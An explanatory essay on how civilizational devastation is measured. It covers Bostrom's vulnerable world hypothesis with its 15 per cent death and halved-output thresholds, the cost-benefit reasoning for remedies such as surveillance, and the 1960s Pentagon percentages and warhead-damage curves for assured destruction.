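# Metrics and Thresholds for Defining Civilizational Devastation

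## Why the vulnerable world hypothesis needs a definition of devastation

Civilizational devastation means harm to humanity as a whole that may fall well short of extinction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He needed a threshold because his paper is about inventions that would devastate civilization unless the world greatly changed how it polices and governs itself. Nuclear planners, forecasters and lawmakers have set quite different thresholds for disaster, so the same invention can meet one but not another.

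The wiki of the online forum LessWrong traces the worry behind the paper back to 1945, when Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must bring itself to destruction. Russell did not say how much ruin would count as destruction, and he hardly needed to in a speech about abolishing war. The threshold matters more once people ask which inventions carry the danger and which freedoms would be worth giving up to avert it.

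### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nuclear weapons were a gray ball, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

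Bostrom's urn is a crude model of invention, and he amends it himself. In a more realistic urn, the balls would have textures that hint at their colour, and elastic bands would tie some of them together. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks the random draw is a poor model of how technology develops. He proposes that researchers map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. To do this, they would need a rule for deciding which technologies count as black balls.

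Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

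### The semi-anarchic default condition

Today's world has all three features of this condition. States lack the surveillance and policing to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to commit illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. The anarchy Bostrom describes is a matter of degree, and it exists even in well-run countries, where murders still happen despite the state's efforts to prevent them.

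He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, but he cites no data. Ćirković warns against treating the group as fixed. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of its members, so politics could shrink or grow it. His main illustration is a character in a novel, so his claim is more a suggestion than a finding.

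Shrinking the residual might also reduce the risk less than one would expect. Nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would need to devastate civilization, so Bostrom spreads the odds roughly evenly over several powers of ten. Halving the residual moves the world only about 0.3 of a power of ten along that scale (the base-10 logarithm of 2). This removes about 10 per cent of the risk if the scale spans three powers of ten and about 5 per cent if it spans six, which agrees with Bostrom's figures.

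### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the harm comes about.

- Type-1, "easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In his example, anyone can build a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.
- Type-2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Imagine that either Cold War superpower could have wiped out the other's arsenal, submarines included, before it could retaliate; fear alone might have pushed one of them to strike.
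- Type-2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each have reason to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. His example is a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.
- Type-0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people go ahead with it because they wrongly expect the benefits to outweigh the costs. Here a physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet, an outcome that existing analyses give a negligible chance.

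All four definitions depend on the notion of devastation. Two of Bostrom's cases, which differ only in severity, show how this notion can determine whether a technology counts as a civilizational vulnerability. In both, a team of five semi-skilled people works for a year. One team produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks such a technology might not quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability, since the great majority of cities could well survive. The other team produces a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, and that technology does qualify.

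### How bad, and how likely

The hypothesis needs a cutoff for severity ("devastation") and another for probability ("extremely likely"). Bostrom puts numbers only on severity, and his wording for both varies. He writes that a black ball "destroys" a civilization, then that civilization will "almost certainly" be destroyed in the informal statement of the hypothesis, and that devastation is "extremely likely" in the exact one. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe switch between "destroyed" and "devastated", give no figure for either, and at one point call devastation "virtually certain". These wordings make different claims. For example, a civilization that has lost 15 per cent of its people has suffered the worst disaster in modern history, but it has not been destroyed.

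The opposing view has the same problem. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis" as a rough converse, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He sees a continuum of positions between the two. But his hypothesis concerns the end of civilization, while the vulnerable world hypothesis sets a lower threshold. Suppose some future weapon makes it nearly certain that a fifth of humanity will die, and nothing worse is ever possible. Both hypotheses would then be true, because the deaths would meet the lower threshold without ending civilization.

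"Extremely likely" also means little without a period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*

 gives the risk of global catastrophe per year, and expects a burst of very fast technological progress to raise it for many years. If the yearly chance of devastation is a constant p, the chance of at least one such event within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year that comes to about 10 per cent in a decade, 63 per cent in a century and 95 per cent in three centuries. With no deadline, almost any steady risk becomes extremely likely in the end. The natural limit is the time for which a vulnerability stays open. Bostrom has it close when affordable protection arrives, or when people lose the ability to do the damage.

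Another question is whose probability counts. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. Bostrom imagines a world where the air could in fact burn, but careful calculation had put the chance at 1 per cent. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might still have gone ahead because they feared a German bomb. Bostrom classes this as a Type-2a vulnerability with a probabilistic harm. The physics of that world made devastation certain once someone tested a bomb, even though the people deciding had estimated, as best they could, that it was very unlikely.

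### What a definition of severity has to fix

A definition of severity must specify a metric for the harm, the cutoff at which an event qualifies, the time window in which harm counts, the baseline for measuring the loss, and whether to add up harm from separate incidents.

Suppose a cheap device lets its owner carry out one attack that kills 120,000 people. In a world of eight billion, one person in a million uses it, and the 8,000 attacks are spread evenly over thirty years. They kill 960 million people, or 12 per cent of humanity. The device devastates civilization under a definition that adds up all these deaths and sets the cutoff at 10 per cent of humanity, but not if the cutoff is 15 per cent.

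The cutoff matters even more when it is uncertain how many people a weapon could kill. Bostrom suggests that if a new technology let an average person easily kill at least a million people, the most that person could kill might be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. On those odds, four-fifths of such technologies would let a lone attacker reach a cutoff of ten million deaths, two-fifths a cutoff of a billion, and one-fifth extinction. The cutoff can also affect which dangers look largest. Bostrom thinks technology probably poses more risk than nature does, but he finds this less clear for devastation than for existential catastrophe, which means extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

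Bostrom's scheme depends on adding up incidents. If each of the 8,000 attacks had to meet the threshold alone, none would come close, at 0.0015 per cent of humanity each. Yet "easy nukes" counts as a vulnerability because hundreds of people, without needing to coordinate, would each destroy at least one city. The Type-2b category could not exist without this kind of addition. Bostrom even allows for a case in which several regimes jointly reach the threshold by each killing its own population. It is harder to decide which technology the total should be attributed to. Nielsen points out that a technology's destructive power depends on the surrounding technologies and institutions. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous where there are fire-retardant materials and fire brigades. The exact statement of the hypothesis accounts for this better than the urn metaphor does, because it refers to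 a set of capabilities rather than a single ball.

A time window limits which deaths are added together, so it can bring the total below a cutoff. If only deaths within the same ten years are combined, the device's death toll counts as 320 million people, or 4 per cent, which is below even the lower cutoff. Short windows suit wars and pandemics but would miss much of the harm from a slowly heating climate, which is one of the four types. For economic losses, the window separates a lasting collapse from a bad year.

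Over a long window, a definition needs a baseline, so that it counts only deaths beyond those that would have happened anyway. About 60 million people die each year, which comes to 15 per cent of eight billion in twenty years. Simply comparing the population before and after does not work, because it ignores expected growth. If the population would otherwise have grown by a billion over the thirty years of attacks but grew by only 40 million, the device would seem to have done no damage. Even extinction needs a baseline. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever happens, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is extinction that comes too early.

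The choice of metric matters because the 960 million deaths might or might not halve world output, depending on who died, where, and what else the attacks destroyed. The metric must also specify which population it measures. Bostrom remarks that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, a loss that a worldwide percentage would understate.

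Whether the world is becoming more vulnerable depends partly on the measure chosen. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts that it is and says he has not seen a data series in which small groups grow more destructive over time. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons that rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

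## Bostrom's definition: 15 per cent of humanity, or half of world output for a decade

Bostrom's definition covers every "destructive" event that is "at least as bad as" one of two benchmarks: 15 per cent of humanity dying, or world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything the world produces in a year) falling by more than half for over a decade. About 8.3 billion people were alive in 2026, so 15 per cent is roughly 1.25 billion deaths.

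Neither benchmark has a modern precedent. Bostrom calculates that 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War as a share of humanity. He estimates that world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years, although in some models the damage to trade lasted much longer.

### What the wording includes

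The word "destructive" matters because population and output can both shrink without anything being destroyed. They might eventually fall a long way if people chose to have fewer children or to work half as much.

The phrase "at least as bad as" makes the definition much broader than the two benchmarks alone. An event can qualify without killing anyone. For example, a virus that left nearly everyone sterile would probably count, and so might a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. A war that killed 10 per cent of humanity and cut output by 40 per cent for eight years would meet neither benchmark, but many people would think it at least as bad as one of them. Applying the definition therefore sometimes requires comparing different kinds of harm, as well as counting deaths and measuring GDP.

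An event has to meet only one of the two benchmarks. A famine that killed 1.25 billion of the world's poorest people would barely reduce world GDP, while a long failure of electricity and trade might halve output and kill far fewer.

Taken literally, the two phrases together have an odd consequence. Write B for how bad an event is. An event E then counts as devastation when

B(E) ≥ the smaller of B(15 per cent die) and B(output halves for over a decade).

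Unless the two benchmarks are equally bad, the milder one is the threshold for every event. If halving output is milder, for example, an event that killed 12 per cent of humanity might be worse than that, and so count as devastation despite falling short of 15 per cent. Bostrom does not say which he thinks is milder. People tend to treat the benchmarks as two separate tests. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of his proposals, compares historical atrocities with the 15 per cent figure alone.

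Only the economic benchmark includes a duration. If output halved but recovered fully after nine years, the loss would not meet it. The benchmark for deaths has no set period, beyond whatever the word "event" implies, and over a long period it becomes unclear which population to take the percentage of. If a disaster killed 1.25 billion people over fifty years, the deaths would equal 15 per cent of the 2026 population, but only 12.5 per cent of a later population of ten billion.

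The death benchmark is a percentage, so the number of deaths it requires grows with the population. In 1950, when the world had about 2.5 billion people, 375 million deaths would have been enough. A weapon that could kill 400 million people could therefore have met the benchmark in 1950, but would fall far short of it now.

### The stricter version, and natural disasters

Bostrom also describes a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, or x-VWH. It holds that at some level of technology an existential catastrophe, rather than just devastation, happens by default. Anyone who accepts the x-VWH should also accept the ordinary hypothesis, provided they agree that an existential catastrophe is at least as bad as losing 15 per cent of humanity. Someone could accept the ordinary hypothesis but reject the x-VWH, because the worst possible weapon might kill a fifth of humanity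 without threatening the rest.

The two versions are easy to confuse. Nielsen, for instance, loosely summarizes the hypothesis as the idea that intelligent species may almost inevitably discover technologies that they use to wipe themselves out. This is closer to the x-VWH.

The stricter version is also harder to support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and circumstances and some may adapt. Anyone who claims that a disaster would cause extinction therefore has to explain why dispersal and adaptation would both fail, which isn't necessary to show devastation in Bostrom's sense.

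Lowering the threshold also weakens the case that technology is more dangerous than nature. Bostrom concedes this in a footnote on natural vulnerabilities, such as a barrage of meteors due to hit the Earth.

He does not explain why, but humanity's long survival suggests one reason. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 0.1 per cent chance of wiping it out each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 5 per cent, so the natural risk of extinction is probably lower than 0.1 per cent per century. (One complication is that nobody would be here to do this calculation if humanity had died out.) Survival is much weaker evidence about smaller disasters, because humanity could have lost 15 per cent of its members many times and recovered.

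In the footnote, Bostrom also assumes that the world is not already losing value at a significant rate. He calls the view that it is the "bleeding world hypothesis". Someone who cares a lot about the people alive today might hold this view, since ageing steadily kills them before they can enjoy the much better lives that advanced technology might bring. By that person's standards, natural processes could cause most of the devastation that happens by default, and delaying technology would itself harm people.

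### Why the bar is below extinction

Bostrom uses the lower bar because he wants to know whether staying in the semi-anarchic default condition would be catastrophic enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. Leaving might require mass surveillance or a world government. He argues that a disaster can justify these measures without killing everyone. Even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably want much more of it if it were necessary to prevent "occasional region-wide destruction". Someone who values living in a sovereign state might reasonably prefer a world government to something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust.

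Both examples assume that the remedy is necessary and that it works. A little algebra shows what happens when either is in doubt. Bostrom does not present his argument this way, but it fits a standard cost-benefit calculation. Let p be the probability of the disaster without the remedy, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the remedy (including any loss of freedom), and d the amount by which the remedy lowers the probability. Without the remedy, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C and still face an expected loss of (p − d)L. The remedy is worth having when

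C + (p − d)L < pL,

which simplifies to

L > C/d.

All the quantities must cover the same period, and C and L must be in the same unit. The formula treats a 1 per cent chance of losing a billion lives as no worse than losing ten million for certain. People especially averse to enormous losses would accept the remedy at a lower L.

So each remedy has its own cutoff, C/d. If disaster is nearly certain and the remedy nearly always works, d is close to 1, and the disaster only has to be worse than the remedy. But if someone gives the vulnerable world hypothesis a one-in-ten chance of being true and sees little danger otherwise, d is at most about 0.1, and the disaster has to be at least about ten times as bad as the remedy. This agrees with Bostrom's remark that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

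The cutoff can be far below or far above 15 per cent, depending on the remedy. As a possible extreme measure, Bostrom describes locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At exactly 1 per cent, a state would imprison a hundred people for every attempt it prevented, so the policy is worthwhile if an attempt on a city is worse than a hundred imprisonments. He expects the public would strongly support this kind of trade-off after a few great cities had been destroyed. Yet if bombs killed everyone in three cities of ten million people each, the dead would make up less than 0.4 per cent of humanity.

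Halting all technological development is at the other extreme. Bostrom thinks this would cause permanent stagnation, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. If he is right, even preventing the certain death of 15 per cent of humanity would not justify it.

### A worked example

One remedy Bostrom considers is a surveillance system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and human officers would decide how to respond. Bostrom estimates that at $140 a person each year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $1.16 trillion a year.

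If we round the cost up to 1 per cent of world output and assume a 1 per cent chance each year that an attack causes a disaster without any remedy, a system that stops nine out of ten such attacks gives a d of 0.9 percentage points. The break-even loss is then 0.01 ÷ 0.009, or about 1.1 years of world output. Bostrom's economic benchmark, the loss of half of world output for ten years, is much higher at five years' worth, ignoring growth and discounting.

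The table compares this system with other remedies for the same 1 per cent yearly risk. Bostrom is the source for the price of surveillance and for the estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove 5 to 10 per cent of the risk. The other inputs are made up for illustration.

| Remedy | Yearly cost (share of world output) | Cut in yearly risk (percentage points) | Break-even loss (years of world output) |
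| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance, counting only money | 1% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Surveillance, with lost freedom valued at 10% of output | 11% | 0.9 | 12 |
| Halving the apocalyptic residual | 1% | 0.05 to 0.1 | 10 to 20 |
| Screening staff in certain biology labs | 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.2 |

A disaster that destroyed five years of output would justify the first and last of these remedies but not the other two. Whether surveillance is justified depends almost entirely on how much people value the freedom they would lose. Bostrom thinks that at $140 a person the system would plausibly save money overall, because it would reduce crime and the cost of policing, courts and prisons. If so, the remaining objections concern freedom and abuse.

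The remedy could itself be abused. If abuse adds a yearly probability e of an equally bad disaster, the net reduction in risk is d − e, and the cutoff rises to C/(d − e). The cutoff grows without limit as e approaches d. If e is larger than d, the remedy does more harm than good, however bad the disaster would be.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes essentially this argument in different terms. It argues that states caused the man-made disasters that came closest to Bostrom's 15 per cent, such as the Mongol conquests, and that a global surveillance state would make massacres easier to carry out. It also argues that at least 15 per cent of people would probably resent and resist such a state, so executing dissenters could itself be a catastrophe.

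The historical examples show that states can kill enormous numbers of people, but they are weaker evidence about the size of e. Some were wars between states, which a world government might prevent, and the step from widespread resentment to mass execution is conjecture. Bostrom accepts that preventive policing or global governance could in theory make civilization more vulnerable overall, but he does not estimate how likely this is.

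The essay also quotes Bostrom as saying that it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without continuous surveillance, and presents this as his response to black balls in general. A reader's comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* correctly objects that the passage is only about a biotechnology that would let a single malicious act kill billions. Even two billion deaths would be about 24 per cent of humanity, so he reserves that demand there for a loss well above his 15 per cent threshold, as one would expect if the threshold rises with the burden of the remedy. Elsewhere, though, he argues that Type-1 vulnerabilities in general may require ubiquitous real-time surveillance.

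### Is 15 per cent arbitrary?

Published criticism of the cutoff itself is scarce, and neither Hanson nor Ćirković disputes it. Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but not for new dangers, and worries about basing policy on unlikely extremes. Nielsen doubts that the semi-anarchic condition would make sense for lifeforms very different from humans. Ćirković cites four earlier journal articles that critically discuss Bostrom's policy suggestions, and adds proposals of his own.

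Bostrom explains why the threshold should be below extinction, but not why it should be 15 per cent rather than 5 or 30.

One reply is that Bostrom is only stipulating how he will use a term. A stipulation cannot be false, though it can be more or less useful, and any line drawn across a continuum will separate cases that are almost the same. A country can set its voting age at 18 without believing that people suddenly become fit to vote on that birthday, as long as it has a reason to put the line around there. Bostrom's reason is that devastation should be bad enough to justify drastic remedies.

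People with other purposes will want other thresholds. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of research against the dangers it creates, so it matters whether a disaster would permanently change humanity's course. According to the report, killing 10 per cent of people probably would not. Sienicki and Sienicki define irreversible collapse without a percentage, as the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future for civilization. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count as devastation under Bostrom's definition, but it would not be a collapse under theirs if the survivors rebuilt.

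Even for Bostrom's own purpose, there is no particular reason to set the cutoff at 15 per cent. The surveillance system in the worked example lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 0.9 percentage points. If the disaster would kill 15 per cent of humanity, the system lowers an average person's yearly risk of dying by 0.135 percentage points, or about 1 in 740. Counting only deaths, a 15 per cent cutoff therefore suits someone who would accept that much extra risk, but no more, to avoid living under surveillance. A 5 per cent cutoff suits someone who would accept at most 1 in 2,200, and a 30 per cent cutoff suits someone who would accept at most 1 in 370. For comparison, about 1 in 140 people die each year from all causes.

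People's attitudes would be hard to measure precisely enough to choose between these numbers. The answers would also vary a lot between people who trust their police and people who have lived under a secret police force, and they would change if the system were less effective.

Some of Bostrom's examples suggest a lower threshold. He thinks the occasional destruction of a region would be enough to win over people who distrust surveillance, yet a region of 400 million people contains just under 5 per cent of humanity. The word "occasional" may explain part of the difference, since the losses from repeated disasters add up.

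His comparison with the world wars suggests another possible rationale, which is that devastation should be worse than anything in modern experience. That rationale would count against a cutoff of 1 or 2 per cent, but 10 or 30 per cent would fit it as well as 15.

Countries can fail to act even when they agree that a danger is serious, so the fact that two world wars did not persuade them to accept a world government may not justify a high bar. Bostrom observes that both superpowers saw nuclear annihilation as a real threat during the Cold War and could have greatly reduced it by giving up most of their weapons. Decades of effort still produced only limited disarmament, which he treats as a failure of collective action.

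The 15 per cent figure is therefore best read as an indication of scale. Its exact value matters little for a technology that would kill 1 per cent of humanity, or 60 per cent, but whether one that would kill 12 or 18 per cent counts as devastating depends mostly on where Bostrom happened to draw the line.

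## Assured destruction: the Pentagon's percentages of the 1960s

Half a century before Bostrom's paper, the United States Department of Defense measured the destruction of a society by the percentage of its people killed and the percentage of its industry destroyed. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted enough nuclear weapons to survive a surprise Soviet attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. He called this capability assured destruction and expected it to deter Soviet leaders from attacking. To work out how many missiles it required, his department had to decide how much damage was enough, and it gave three different answers between 1963 and 1968.

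### Three sets of percentages

McNamara set out the most detailed version in a draft memo of 13 November 1963, which the budget director, Kermit Gordon, summarized in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963). After absorbing a Soviet first strike, US forces had to be able to destroy 150 cities, 30 per cent of the Soviet population (68 million people), 50 per cent of industrial capacity, and the Soviet government and military controls.

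A year later McNamara lowered the threshold for deaths and raised it for industrial damage. In the Department of Defense memo *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, dated 3 December 1964, he wrote that the Soviet Union would be destroyed as a national society if it lost 25 per cent of its people (55 million) and more than two-thirds of its industrial capacity.

By January 1968 McNamara had lowered the population figure again. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) quotes his statement to Congress that the ability to destroy "one-fifth to one-fourth" of the Soviet population would be an effective deterrent. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by two of his former officials, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, gives the requirement as destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry. According to the Office of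 the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the book, they described these numbers as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and accepted by the president, Congress and apparently the public.

McNamara conceded in the 1964 memo that the question of how much destruction would deter an attack "cannot be answered precisely". In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), he wrote that "we cannot and need not state with precision" what was required.

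The drop in the requirement from two-thirds of Soviet industry to half may partly reflect a change in how analysts measured industrial capacity. Until 1965, they used an index that gave extra weight to war industries. These were concentrated in a few places, so a small attack seemed to destroy a large share of the total. In 1965 the analysts switched to total industrial output, and their damage estimates fell for attacks of every size. McNamara did not give this as his reason for changing the requirement, but the timing fits.

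### The curve of diminishing returns

The analysts began with the whole US force and subtracted the weapons that would be lost to a Soviet first strike, malfunctions, or Soviet defences. They then assigned the remaining warheads to Soviet cities so as to kill as many people as possible, and repeated the calculation for attacks of different sizes.

*The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), reprints McNamara's results. The rows below assume one-megaton warheads and little protection against fallout. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the extra deaths per extra warhead compared with the row above.

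| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per extra warhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

Each additional warhead does less damage because the largest cities are targeted first. McNamara explained that beyond about 850 warheads, the United States would be attacking places with fewer than 20,000 people. Strategists call the bend in the damage curve the "knee" and put it at about 400 megatons. Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 warheads would kill another 11 per cent of the population but destroy only another 3 per cent of industry.

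The 1964 percentages are just below the knee of the curve. An attack with 200 warheads falls short of both percentages, and one with 400 exceeds them. McNamara later began to state the requirement in warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a compilation of his statements, records him telling the Senate that the ability to detonate 400 one-megaton warheads over Soviet cities would be a completely adequate deterrent.

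The position of the curve's knee depended on where Soviet people and factories were, and had no obvious connection to how much damage Soviet society could survive. If the same population had lived in fifty huge cities, the curve would have flattened much earlier, but the country would not necessarily have been easier to ruin.

The bend is also sharp only for industry. Deaths per warhead fall fairly steadily, so no row is an obvious place to stop. Yet on these figures the population percentage determined how many warheads were needed, because 100 were enough to destroy half of Soviet industry. The number needed also depended on Soviet civil defence. McNamara's table has a second set of estimates for a Soviet Union with nationwide fallout shelters, in which 400 warheads kill 21 per cent of the population instead of 28. Killing 25 per cent would then take roughly 560.

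Major W. Y. Smith, a White House aide, raised a more basic problem in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* (1963). He pointed out that diminishing returns do not show where to stop, since another missile is still worth buying as long as its benefit exceeds its cost. He was writing about missiles meant to save American and European lives by destroying Soviet weapons. On the Pentagon's figures, 450 extra missiles would save 45 million people at about $60 per life, which seems too low a cost to justify stopping. He wondered whether it was absurd to value lives that way. For assured destruction, the equivalent question is how much more deterrence the United States would get by threatening another tenth of the Soviet population, and the curve does not show this.

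### Missiles and budgets

Gordon attached the Pentagon's estimates of the damage that different numbers of Minuteman missiles, the main US land-based missile, could do by mid-1969. Under expected conditions, the United States could meet the 1963 percentages without any Minutemen, because its other forces would kill half of the Soviet population and destroy 57 per cent of industry. Under pessimistic conditions, 950 Minutemen would bring the totals to 29 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry, and 1,000 would bring them to 30 and 51 per cent.

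The case for a large Minuteman force therefore depended on the pessimistic conditions. Carl Kaysen, another White House adviser, attacked them in a comment that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. The pessimistic case assumed that six separate things would all go badly for the United States. Even if each was as likely as not, Kaysen calculated, the chance of all six together was 1 in 64, or less than 2 per cent. (This treats them as independent, although a single intelligence failure could make several go wrong at once.)

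Kaysen was commenting on a draft from August 1963, in which the Pentagon planned for 1,200 Minuteman missiles and estimated that, under pessimistic conditions, they would kill 30 per cent of the population and destroy 51 per cent of industry. By November, the stated requirement was 30 and 50 per cent. Officials may have fitted the requirement to the planned force, or they may have sized the force to meet a requirement they already had in mind.

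Kaysen's comparison of three successive budgets supports the former explanation. The Pentagon justified its missiles in 1961 by the need to attack Soviet forces, in 1962 by the need to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 by assured destruction. The planned number of missiles stayed at around 2,000. Kaysen suggested that McNamara might regard this as the minimum the armed services would accept. He also predicted that Enthoven would respond to his criticism by changing the rationale but not the figures.

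Gordon wanted to build Minuteman missiles more slowly, which would have cut $571 million from the 1965 budget request. *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963* reports that McNamara rejected the budget office's proposals and that the dispute went to the president. Only one of the three objections Gordon listed to his plan concerned Soviet strength. The others were that the military chiefs had already agreed to McNamara's numbers and that Congress and the public might not accept a defence budget with no further build-up of strategic forces.

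The Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 Minuteman missiles, but McNamara eventually settled on 1,000. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, later said that McNamara picked a number Congress would find "acceptably large", though McNamara himself could not show that it was strategically necessary (quoted in the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

Almost any fixed standard was useful against demands like these, since even an arbitrary limit can help when the alternative is no limit. *In the Shadow of MAD*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, calls the percentages "arbitrary assumptions" and quotes the Pentagon adviser William Kaufmann, who remembered McNamara repeatedly asking him what the ceiling was.

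### What counted as a "viable society"

McNamara often described the goal as destroying the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), he spoke of damaging an attacker until its society was "no longer viable in twentieth-century terms", but he did not define viability.

Military planners used the same word in a June 1964 review of the guidance for the US nuclear war plan, obtained by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group at George Washington University. The Joint Staff, the officers who work for the military chiefs, believed that the existing goals were enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society. One goal was to destroy 70 per cent of Soviet industrial floor space.

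China was more difficult because 84 per cent of its people lived in the countryside. Killing 30 per cent of the population, or 212 million people, would have required an "exorbitant weight of effort". After the 30 largest cities, each additional weapon achieved much less. The Joint Staff therefore proposed targeting 30 cities instead of 50, destroying half of industrial floor space instead of 70 per cent, and killing 30 per cent of city dwellers. They concluded that China would then "no longer be a viable nation".

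Only 16 per cent of Chinese people lived in cities, so 30 per cent of city dwellers was less than 5 per cent of the population, or about 34 million people. The planners could have justified a low threshold by arguing that China could not function without the government and industry concentrated in its cities, although a nation of farmers depends less on its cities than an industrial one does, which is a reason for a higher threshold. The planners had a recent study of what it would take to destroy both countries as viable societies, but the reasons the Archive reports for lowering the goals concern the number of weapons required.

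The Joint Staff also considered using deaths as the main measure and giving less weight to industry. Deaths and industrial damage are hard to separate in practice. A Defense Department estimate from the early 1960s put Soviet deaths from an attack on military targets alone at 55 million, a number McNamara later gave as 25 per cent of the population. In *Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) Targeting Philosophy* (1977), Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, estimated that a plan aimed mainly at industry would kill about 33 per cent of the Soviet population.

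These estimates covered only part of the harm. According to the National Security Archive, planners counted blast damage but ignored fire, which would have added greatly to the destruction of cities. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, points out that fatality estimates also leave out the survivors' longer-term prospects. Those prospects, and the viability of the society itself, would depend on food and medical supplies and on how quickly people adapted to radically unfamiliar social conditions.

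The one relevant historical case was the Soviet Union, which lost roughly 27 million people, or about one in seven, in the Second World War and emerged as a superpower. This suggests that the cutoff belonged above 14 per cent, although those deaths were spread over four years and the government survived. The case does not help in choosing among 20, 25 and 30 per cent.

### Enough to deter whom?

McNamara claimed that the losses specified by his 1964 percentages would destroy the Soviet Union as a society. He also claimed that they would be an intolerable punishment and so an effective deterrent, which could be true even if the first claim was false. Bundy wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would recognize even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as "a catastrophic blunder". If he was right, a tiny fraction of the Pentagon's percentages would have been enough to deter the Soviet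 Union.

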